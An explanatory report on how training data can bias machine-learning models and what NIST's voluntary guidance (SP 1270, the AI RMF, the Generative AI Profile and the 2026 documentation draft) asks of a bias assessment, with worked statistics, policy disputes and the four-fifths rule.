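# Assessing Training Data for Bias Under NIST Guidance, and What It Tells Us About AI Behaviour

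## What bias in training data is and how it reaches a model

A machine learning model learns most of its behaviour from examples. Developers gather data, such as X-rays with diagnoses attached or text from the web, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the data. Bias in training data is, roughly, a consistent distortion in these examples, which the model can learn too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement science and technical standards, publishes voluntary guidance on how to look for it.

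In a well-known study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same pool and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

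The pooled score overstated how well the network detected pneumonia, because a network could score well by identifying which hospital an image came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, scored 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for both. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network within each hospital separately, where that cue doesn't help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

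These results do not quite prove that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, so the researchers built new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score lagged behind. The researchers could not say which other differences between the hospitals might have mattered.

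Later medical models had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes X-ray models that lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Models trained on images from a single region also did well on internal tests and poorly on outside ones. In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described a skin cancer model that had learned to associate clinicians' pen marks with malignant lesions, and gave 40% more false positives when marks were present. The article's tool is G-AUDIT, which *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) introduced. It ranks a dataset's attributes before training, by how useful each would be for guessing the label and how easily a model could detect it. In the pneumonia data, hospital of origin would presumably have ranked near the top on both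 measures.

### What counts as bias

Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly than newspapers do, to mean a systematic departure from a reference value. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the error that remains after random error has averaged out over many repetitions. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased. Averaging repeated weighings won't correct it, though it would reduce the noise in a scale that varies randomly by half a kilo either way.

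Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that if measurement errors in training data are only random noise, a model with enough data ends up about where correct measurements would have taken it. But if the errors differ between groups, more data of the same kind just makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

Any claim of bias therefore requires comparing the dataset with a reference. The reference is usually the population of people, texts or cases that the dataset is supposed to represent, but it can also be a task or an agreed standard. A skew is a measurable difference between a dataset and its reference, so whether a dataset is skewed depends on the reference chosen. Mount Sinai's 34.2% may have been about right for Mount Sinai, whose patients were older and mostly had their X-rays taken on portable machines.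 The problem was using the pool to represent hospitals in general.

NIST's main treatment of the subject is *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev et al., 2022), which NIST numbers Special Publication 1270. It starts from the statistical definition of bias, which it calls too narrow, and sorts AI bias into three categories: systemic, statistical and computational, and human.

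Systemic bias comes from the way institutions work. It can arise when most people follow the existing rules, even if no individual is prejudiced. For example, police often patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so make more arrests there. A developer who uses arrests as a proxy (a recorded stand-in) for crime builds the patrol pattern into the data.

Statistical and computational bias arises when a sample does not represent its population, or when processing distorts the data. Researchers trained many early image models on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India than in photographs from North America and Western Europe.

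Human bias enters training data through the judgement of the people who handle it. Someone who labels sentences as positive or negative may record a personal perception as the correct answer, and someone who chooses sources may keep the ones that fit a prior belief. Systematic errors in the labels are called label bias, and they cause the model to train on wrong answers.

These categories overlap. Suresh and Guttag classify the arrest records as measurement bias, which is statistical in NIST's scheme. The categories are probably most useful as a list of places to look for bias, and NIST complains that people look in only one of them. NIST announced the publication with a drawing of an iceberg, with technical biases above the waterline and human and systemic biases below it.

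### Representative data and deliberate skew

A dataset that matches the world can still be biased. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. A perfect sample of photographs of those executives would be 95% men, and an image search built on it would show almost only men for "CEO". Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, a misalignment between the world as it is and the values a model should reflect. They do not name a correct percentage, and they think the people affected should have a say in it. They note that Google changed its results to show more women.

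Whether a difference between groups counts as bias depends on what one already believes about the world. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a case where a variable relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic but "in principle it should not". Applying that last clause requires a judgment that counting cannot settle. Someone who takes the recorded differences in a table of salaries or test scores as a fair picture of real ones will see no bias, while someone who assumes that the groups are equal underneath will see plenty.

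Nor does collecting more data always help. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She adds photographs of women until the sexes are equal in number, and performance on women improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and it marks women down. He adds more women too, and nothing changes, because the new ratings come from the same kind of raters as the old ones. Her data had too few women. His had label bias. (A well-known medical case, in which past spending stood in for medical need, went wrong in much the same way.)

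A model can also perform worse on small groups even when the sampling is perfect. Training usually minimises the average error over the whole dataset. If group B makes up 5% of the examples, the average is 0.95 × (error on A) + 0.05 × (error on B). Halving B's error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the average by half a percentage point, and so does cutting A's error rate by slightly more than half a point. The model also has fewer examples of B to learn from. A developer may therefore over-sample B on purpose, which improves the model even though it makes the dataset less representative.

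A skew in training data can be sensible. Schwartz and colleagues accept that some bias is "purposeful and beneficial", and give the example of shopping systems that model customers' leanings to show them things they like. Other skews don't matter for the model's task. A dataset of commercial contracts contains very little poetry, which is fine if the model is going to read contracts.

### Where bias enters as developers build a model

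Schwartz and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into pre-design, design and development, and deployment, with testing throughout. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data for many tasks that nobody fixed in advance, so its design and development stage needs to be divided further. Developers collect data, filter it, pretrain the model and post-train it before deploying it.

Data collection favours whatever is easy to get. Text from a social media platform mostly represents that platform's active users. People also tend to drop out of a product's data when the product serves them badly. Non-native English speakers, for instance, are less likely to use voice assistants, so recordings of actual use contain less of their speech. Retraining an assistant on those recordings therefore does less to improve it for them.

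A data filter, the rule or classifier that then determines which items stay, can create a skew that the raw collection did not have. Schwartz and colleagues mention hate speech detectors that treat markers of dialect as signs of toxicity. A developer who cleaned web text with such a detector would throw out a lot of harmless writing by speakers of that dialect.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the data that remain, and here the mathematics explains why it reproduces regularities. Suppose that in the training text the words "the nurse said that" lead to "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20% of the time, and that the model gives "she" a probability p. The standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. On average, then, it is

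−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), so p = 0.8. The model scores best when its prediction matches the frequency in the data. The formula doesn't depend on why the frequency is 80%, so grammar, employment statistics, stereotypes and the look of a particular hospital's X-rays all count the same if they help prediction. Real models never match every frequency exactly, but training pushes them toward doing so.

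Outputs can also be more skewed than the data. If "she" appears in 80% of the relevant training examples and the software always picks the most likely word, it will use "she" 100% of the time. NIST calls this amplification bias in its glossary.

A different problem comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Levels of HbA1c, the usual blood measure for diabetes, vary in complex ways with ethnicity and sex. Suresh and Guttag argue that a single model of diabetic complications is therefore unlikely to be best for any group, even if the training data contain equal numbers of people from each group.

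Post-training uses further examples, ratings and rewards to shape how the model responds, and it can introduce new habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and some of the model's outputs mentioning goblins went back into later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Because the habit came from a reward, inspecting the original web text would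 not have revealed its cause.

Testing before release can miss bias in a model because the test data may be biased too. Suresh and Guttag point to two benchmarks for facial analysis in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. A system could fail badly on those women and still get a good overall score.

Deploying a model for a purpose it wasn't designed for can undo careful work at every earlier step. Several US cities used an algorithm to assess homeless people for housing, although its developers had designed it for preliminary screening, and the developers began to phase it out. Courts have used tools that predict reoffending to help set sentence lengths. In cases like these, the training data may be adequate for the original purpose but wrong for the new one.

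### Skew, behaviour and harm

Arguments about biased data often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the data are skewed, whether the skew changes the model's behaviour, and whether anyone is harmed. Comparing the data with a reference can show whether they are skewed. It is harder to show that the skew changes the model's behaviour, since that behaviour might have another cause. The most direct test is to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results, as Zech and colleagues did. Assessing harm requires looking at what happens to people. Suresh and Guttag, borrowing from earlier work, distinguish allocative harm, where a group loses out on opportunities or resources, from representational harm, where a system demeans a group or reinforces a stereotype about it.

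Bias can change a model's behaviour without harming anyone. OpenAI's goblins were a real change in behaviour with a known cause, but they hurt nobody. The pneumonia network's dataset was skewed, and the skew was shown to affect its behaviour, but the screening task was a simulation and no patient's treatment depended on it.

A larger and more recent study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women consistently appear younger than men. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's images showed women as younger. The skew is therefore well established, at least when compared with the American workforce.

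Language models carry the same association. In GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, social categories that leaned more male also leaned older, with a correlation of 0.87. Nature Asia reports that when the researchers had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average. When it then rated résumés, it scored older men higher. This is good evidence about behaviour but weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody retrained ChatGPT on text with the age gap removed, and post-training may also have contributed.

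Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 459 people. Searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' age-related gender bias, in both their beliefs and their hiring preferences. That comes close to representational harm. Allocative harm would require an employer to screen real applicants this way, but the résumés ChatGPT wrote were for fictional people.

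## What NIST guidance asks of a training data assessment

Four NIST documents deal with bias in training data, or with something close to it. Special Publication 1270, from 2022, explains what bias is and how to think about datasets. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from 2023, covers how an organisation should manage AI risks of every kind. A 2024 supplement on generative AI contains the most detailed checklist for training data, and a 2026 draft covers what developers should publish about their datasets. All four are voluntary, and none sets a threshold at which a dataset counts as biased or requires developers to run a particular test.

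### Fit, imbalance and social context in SP 1270

SP 1270 (Schwartz et al.) first asks whether a dataset exists that suits the system's purpose. It criticizes developers for often starting with whatever data are available and then adapting the question to fit. Developers also often reuse datasets, so data collected in one place and year for one purpose end up training models for a very different one. According to SP 1270, it makes no sense to call a model biased without saying what task it is for.

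For the statistical side of fit, they recommend starting with simple measures. A class imbalance measure compares the number of examples in each group, and a label imbalance measure compares how often each group receives a given label. They also suggest looking for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole dataset disappears or reverses when the data is split into parts. For example, a company could hire men and women at the same rate overall, even though women did worse in every department, if women mostly applied to the departments that had the highest hiring rates. Causal graphs, which show how some variables influence others, can help find direct discrimination.

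Developers who find an imbalance can rebalance the data, but Schwartz and colleagues doubt that mathematics can always make up for a poor sample. Most correction methods also use information about race, sex or other protected characteristics. In the United States, a lender or employer who adjusts a model with that information risks a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating someone less favourably because of the characteristic. Firms in these fields are therefore more likely to change the input variables or the model's settings. They still need to know which group people belong to in order to test for bias, and often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

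Statistics can also lose the context that gives data their meaning. SP 1270 illustrates this with word embeddings, which represent words as positions in a mathematical space, so that one can add and subtract them. The sum "doctor" − "father" + "mother" might come out as "nurse". This could reflect a stereotype about professions or the verb "to nurse", which English speakers connect with mothers for a different reason, and one can't tell which from the arithmetic. Schwartz and colleagues want developers to involve the people affected and examine local norms from the design stage. This is sensible advice, but a developer who follows it can't know when she has done enough.

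Schwartz and colleagues also worry that the people who prepare the data may introduce bias. For instance, someone has to decide what to do with incomplete records. Records of marginalised groups may have more gaps, so a team that deletes every incomplete row can delete a disproportionate number of people from those groups. Schwartz and colleagues ask teams to document where human judgement could have introduced bias. Without such notes, it would be hard to tell from the finished dataset what was missing.

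### What the AI RMF adds

NIST divides the AI RMF into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map establishes what a system is for and what could go wrong, Measure tests for those risks, and Manage deals with the results. Each function has short numbered outcomes that describe what an organisation should achieve, but not how. Measure 2.11, the one-sentence outcome on bias, is that organisations evaluate fairness and bias, "as identified in the MAP function", and document the results.

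Most of the framework's guidance on data is in the Map function. Map 1.1 covers the system's intended purposes, users and settings. Under Map 2.3, developers should identify and document issues of data collection and selection, such as availability, representativeness and suitability. Map 4.1 extends this to the technical and legal risks of third-party data.

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia-detection network on X-rays from two hospitals. Under Map 1.1, a developer would have recorded that the network was meant for hospitals in general. Under Map 2.3, the developer would have had to consider whether two hospitals could represent all of them, when one had nearly thirty times the pneumonia rate of the other. Under Measure 2.5, the developer would have documented how far the network's results generalise beyond the conditions of its development, including its weaker score in Indiana. But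 the framework has no instruction to compare pneumonia rates by hospital, and no guidance on how large a difference should cause concern.

The framework leaves many other choices to the organisation. The organisation sets its own risk tolerance under Map 1.5 and picks its own metrics under Measure 1.1, starting with the most significant risks. Under Measure 1.1, it should also record the risks it will not or cannot measure. This may be the framework's most useful recommendation for data assessments, because an outsider can at least see which checks the organisation did not make.

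NIST describes bias as "broader than demographic balance and data representativeness", so a balanced dataset does not rule it out. It adds that a system whose predictions are fairly even across groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities. NIST also says that the actions in the framework are not a checklist. When it published the framework, NIST had not yet evaluated whether using it makes AI systems more trustworthy, and left that evaluation for later.

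### The checklist in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and numbered AI 600-1, applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks, one of which is "harmful bias or homogenization", and then lists suggested actions under the framework's outcomes. The fullest one on training data is MS-2.11-004, the fourth action under Measure 2.11. It asks organisations to "review, document, and measure" sources of bias in both training data and test data, and names eight things to look at:

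1. Differences in outcomes across groups and within them, including groups that intersect. In a table of loan decisions, this means comparing approval rates for older women as well as for women and for older people.
2. The completeness, representativeness and balance of the data sources. A collection of news articles might lack certain years, regions or kinds of newspaper.
3. Coverage of demographic groups and subgroups. A set of voice recordings could include plenty of Scottish speakers and hardly any over seventy.
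4. Latent systemic bias in images, text, audio and other unstructured data. There is usually no column to count here, and the bias lies in associations, such as the tendency of online images to show women as younger than men.
5. Input features that could serve as proxies for group membership, or give rise to bias in some other way. NIST's examples of proxies are image metadata and dialect.
6. The effect of the digital divide, meaning unequal access to the internet and to devices. People who are seldom online write little of the text on the web.
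7. The filtering of hate speech or other content, which can remove harmless writing along with the abuse.
8. The prevalence of AI-generated material in the training data.

Some of these categories overlap. A speech dataset with few older speakers has problems with coverage and representativeness, and probably reflects the digital divide as well. It doesn't much matter which category an assessor chooses for it.

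A more serious difficulty is that the action does not specify what the data should represent. For a hiring model, the reference population might be everyone in one country who is qualified for the job. For a chatbot with users everywhere, it could be the world's population, its internet users, the product's customers or all the text ever published. An assessor who uses the list should probably choose a reference first and write it down, which is consistent with Map 1.1 and Map 2.3.

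The list also has little on label bias. Comparing outcomes across groups would show whether one group gets lower ratings, but not whether those ratings are wrong. The profile covers this elsewhere. Under MS-2.8-002, organisations should document the instructions they give to data annotators, and under MS-2.13-001 they should estimate the bias and variance in their metrics or in structured human feedback. A developer who worked through only MS-2.11-004 could easily overlook something like the reward that trained ChatGPT to mention goblins.

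Three shorter actions also concern bias in training data. In MS-2.6-002, which is listed under safety, NIST asks organisations to assess the "existence or levels" of harmful bias in the data. The same sentence also covers intellectual property infringement, privacy violations, obscenity, extremism, violence and information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because of the word "or", it would seem to be enough for an organisation to state only that the data contain some harmful bias.

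In MS-2.10-003, NIST asks organisations to verify that they have removed duplicates from the training data, particularly duplicates of synthetic data. NIST lists this action under privacy, but the only risk it attaches is harmful bias and homogenisation. Duplicates can affect both privacy and bias, because a model that sees the same text many times is more likely to repeat it word for word, and the text also has more influence on everything else the model learns.

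In MS-2.11-005, NIST asks for the proportion of synthetic to non-synthetic data, and for a check that the data are not "overly homogenous or GAI-produced" (GAI means generative AI). It gives no numerical threshold for "overly". These steps are meant to prevent model collapse, in which a model that relies too heavily on synthetic data stops producing some kinds of output found in the original data.

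The profile is more specific about testing outputs. MS-2.11-001 names benchmarks such as Winogender, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. MS-2.11-002 lists fairness metrics such as demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a given result. These are only suggestions, but the profile has no comparable list for training data, which suggests that NIST had a clearer idea of how to test a model than a dataset.

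That may be partly due to how NIST wrote the profile. Its public working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. It did not treat bias in training data as a separate subject, and NIST expected to add more in later revisions.

Thresholds would have been hard to defend anyway. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that people disagree about when a disparity between groups is a harm, because they disagree about what to compare it with. For its own examples, it favours cases where someone ends up worse off than they would have been without any AI system. This avoids that disagreement but doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular gap in a dataset is too large.

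If a developer finds a problem, MG-2.2-004, under Manage, suggests re-sampling the data, re-ranking outputs or adversarial training (which usually means training the model against a second model trained to detect the bias). It doesn't recommend one over the others or explain how to confirm that the remedy worked.

### What developers would publish under the 2026 draft

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026, AI 300-1) covers what developers should tell the public, rather than what they should check. It is a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that NIST writes and then hands to a standards body. It will go first to the US committee on AI standards and then, if that committee agrees, to the international one, where other countries can change it. As is usual in standards, the draft's many "shall" statements apply only to developers who want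 to claim conformity.

The word "bias" does not appear in the draft. The closest material is in the default profile for datasets, a long form with numbered fields. Field 5.1 is for analyses of what the data contain, such as "label consistency" and "data balance". Field 5.1.1, on validation, is for methods and results that bear on whether the dataset suits its intended uses, including "assessments of the adequacy of the data distribution". An assessor could report most of the 2024 checklist in these two fields, but could also fill them in without mentioning people, since "balance" could mean balance between topics, languages or file types.

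Developers have to complete the validation field only if the dataset has at least one defined task, application or use case. Otherwise the field is optional, though the draft still recommends some analysis under field 5.1. A set of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia clearly has a task, but it is less clear whether a few trillion words of web text do. The draft doesn't settle whether pretraining a language model counts as a use case, so one company might complete the field while another leaves it empty on the grounds that its text has no defined task.

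Other fields cover parts of the 2024 checklist under plainer names. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend describing coverage gaps that users might not notice, any filtering, the annotators and how much they agreed, and the share of synthetic content. Describing how the data was sampled is optional. A risk analysis is required if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to the dataset or a similar one. If "similar" is read broadly, this could bring bias back into the documentation for text scraped from the web, which critics have studied for years.

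A developer can also avoid most of this by claiming conformity to the base template, a shorter form on which the whole evaluation section is optional. Even the default form for models only recommends a description of the training data, and it lets developers relax the dataset requirements when they can't get or reveal the information. A company could therefore publish conforming documentation for a language model without disclosing anything about the text it trained the model on.

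Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge this trade-off. They want documentation to be informative but to leave out personal data and trade secrets, and they expect public documents to contain less than internal ones. This approach may well persuade more companies to publish something, but it does little to help outsiders find out whether a model's training data are skewed.

NIST's earlier *Extended Outline* (2025) asked reviewers which parts of the templates NIST should require, recommend or merely suggest. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the advocacy group asked for clearer guidance on data governance, on putting the standard into practice and on documenting whole AI systems. The 2026 draft still leaves out whole systems, on the grounds that practice there is less mature.

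Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the US. In August, NIST still listed the text as an initial public draft, and no final version seems to have followed.

### The dispute over the framework's wording

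NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile because President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required it. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, after the profile had been published. The profile was voluntary, so the revocation did not cancel any legal duties under it, and NIST did not withdraw it.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which directed NIST to revise the AI RMF. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that NIST was to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change, and does not list bias among the removals.

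How much this would change a data assessment depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The clearest DEI passage in the framework is the heading of Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Map 1.2 calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity. Both concern who does the work. Measure 2.11 and Map 2.3, which cover the bias evaluation and the choice of data, contain none of the listed terms. The framework's account of fairness is a borderline case because it mentions "equality and equity". A literal edit would therefore barely change the provisions on data. A broader one might extend to the demographic items in MS-2.11-004, although those are in the Generative AI Profile, which the instruction doesn't name.

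On the day the plan came out, the president signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to large language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second means that developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in guidance to put the principles into their contracts and get documentation from vendors, such as a model, system or data card. The order itself doesn't require anyone to assess training data.

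The administration bases its case on accuracy. The order's leading example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. The order attributes this to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. The Action Plan, as quoted by IAPP, calls for AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

Choosing data that differ from the world as it is, as in the chief executives example, requires a value judgement, and people can fairly object to a federal agency encouraging one such judgement in a technical document. They can also argue that the make-up of a development team is a matter of employment policy and does not belong in guidance on measuring risk.

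However, the passages at issue had a practical purpose. NIST wanted diverse teams because it thought they share their assumptions more openly and so notice problems that others miss. If that is true, removing the passages will make data assessments somewhat worse, even if NIST keeps every word about data. Editing the framework also would not change the law. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* points out that federal anti-discrimination statutes still apply to AI systems. Employers and lenders will still have to consider race and sex in their data, perhaps with less guidance on how to do it.

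Frequent rewriting could also somewhat reduce the framework's influence, because allies have less reason to align with a text that changes with each administration. In a keynote on NIST's AI work, Schlenoff quoted IBM's advice that the US should keep using the framework to align its AI policy with its allies' policies. IBM gave this advice before the Action Plan came out and was not commenting on the revision.

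NIST published the framework without evidence of its effects, so it's hard to say how much the disputed passages ever affected what developers did. If NIST makes only the listed deletions, data assessment will probably change little. It would change much more if NIST treated every mention of demographic groups as a reference to DEI.

So far neither has happened. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks in slides from March 2026, and by August NIST had added a notice to the online framework that a revised version was in progress. As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published one. SP 1270, version 1.0 of the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile are all still current, and AI 300-1 is a draft.

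NIST's vocabulary is changing, so successors to this guidance on bias might not have "AI" in their titles. In November 2026, NIST released a draft on attacks against machine learning, SP 2400-102, that refers throughout to "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems (NIST, 2026).

### How voluntary guidance acquires legal force

Schwartz and colleagues state that SP 1270 creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. The rest of NIST's guidance is also voluntary, and NIST can't punish a developer who ignores it. But other institutions can and do make it binding, mainly through contracts and statutes.

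If a government agency or any other buyer writes the AI RMF into a contract, a vendor that skips the bias evaluation can be in breach. According to Schlenoff, NIST works closely with federal agencies' chief AI officers and plans to give agencies more help in using the framework to carry out the budget office's guidance. Measure 2.11 could therefore end up in vendors' federal contracts, alongside the new clauses on ideological neutrality. A buyer who cares about training data would need to set more specific requirements than the framework does, because a vendor can evaluate bias and document the results without doing it well.

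State legislatures can refer to NIST too. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough by itself to prove intent.

The act also gives a company a defence against liability if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. This gives the checklist in MS-2.11-004 some legal value in Texas. It is less clear how many of the profile's suggestions a company must follow to comply substantially, since NIST never meant anyone to adopt them all. Texas holds regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the provision is probably unchanged.

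Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, as first passed, gave NIST's work a larger role. It required companies that deployed such systems to run a risk management programme, and the AI RMF was one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that found and fixed a violation had a defence if it otherwise complied with the framework. Unlike the Texas law, the act covered unlawful differences in impact as well as deliberate discrimination, which would have given companies a much stronger reason to look for skew in their data.

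The Colorado legislature postponed the start of the state's act from February to June 2026. In December 2025, a federal executive order against state AI laws singled out the act on the grounds that a ban on differential impact could force models to give false results. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the act's terms have remained in dispute, and the 2024 text is not a safe guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

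The Texas defence is tied to the latest version of the profile, so if NIST rewrites the profile, the standard that a Texas company has to meet will change without any vote in Texas. If NIST removed the demographic items from MS-2.11-004, for example, a company could rely on the defence without checking which groups its training data cover.

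## Measuring balance when groups and outcomes are recorded

NIST's 2024 checklist starts with differences in outcomes, balance and coverage. These are easiest to measure when the training data form a table in which each row is a person, one column gives the person's group and another gives the outcome, such as whether a bank approved a loan. An assessor can then simply count. (Collections of web text have no group column and need other methods.)

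The representation ratio compares a group's size in the data with its size in the reference population:

representation ratio = (share of the dataset) / (share of the reference population).

Suppose 800 of the 10,000 rows in a lender's table, or 8%, are for rural applicants, while 20% of adults in the area the lender serves are rural. The ratio of these shares is 0.08/0.20 = 0.4, so the table has fewer than half as many rural applicants as it would if it matched the area. A ratio of 1 would mean the shares match, but the lender could still have turned down every rural applicant.

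The assessor compares outcomes by calculating the rate of favourable decisions in each group. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, gives an example in its *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*. An employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5.

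The difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions. The EEOC also describes a hypothetical employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 suggests little disparity. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The ratio depends on whether it compares pass rates or rejection rates, while the difference is 6 percentage points either way. Publishing the raw counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

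Any of these gaps could be luck. A standard significance test divides the difference in rates by the spread one would expect from chance alone:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the group sizes, and p the rate for everyone together. For the EEOC's 120 applicants, p is 0.5 and z is 3.1. If both groups had the same underlying chance of being hired, a gap that large would come up about twice in a thousand tries. The usual cut-off is 1.96, or one in twenty. For small tables, assessors generally use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly instead of approximating it.

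Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that both hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has ten applicants of each sex, and if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the gap would have reversed. The other has a hundred of each, so its gap means more, though z is only 1.6. With a thousand of each, z would be 5.2. In a very large table, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, the difference between approval rates of 50% and 49.5% passes the usual cut-off. An assessor therefore needs to report both the size of the gap and the test result.

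### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the outcome ratio, 0.8, comes from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by employers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to practices that look neutral but exclude more of one group without a good reason. Lawyers call this effect disparate impact. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither was closely related to performance in the jobs.

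Officials then needed a way to decide which gaps to investigate. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for the number, only an anecdote that the drafters chose 80% as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a statistical test, but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not run one.

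Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), now in the Code of Federal Regulations. They generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Compared with the white rate, the other three groups' ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian rate is below the threshold.

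The rule was a way of sorting cases at a time when, Watkins and Chen note, the EEOC had up to 80,000 investigations a year. The Guidelines also make exceptions. A smaller gap can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms" or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small or a recruiting drive brought in an unusual set of applicants.

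Courts have mostly declined to treat the rule as law. According to Raghavan and Kim, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Even a convincing gap doesn't decide the case, because the employer can then justify the practice, and the people suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The main US fair-lending regulations don't mention the rule, as Watkins and Chen point out, so a bank whose loan table scores 0.81 hasn't passed any legal test.

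The rule's standing in employment law is now in doubt as well. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It objected that they allow liability for unequal effects whether or not the employer is likely to have intended them, and so push employers towards racial balancing. Under the opinion, plaintiffs could still use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former officials have criticised the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

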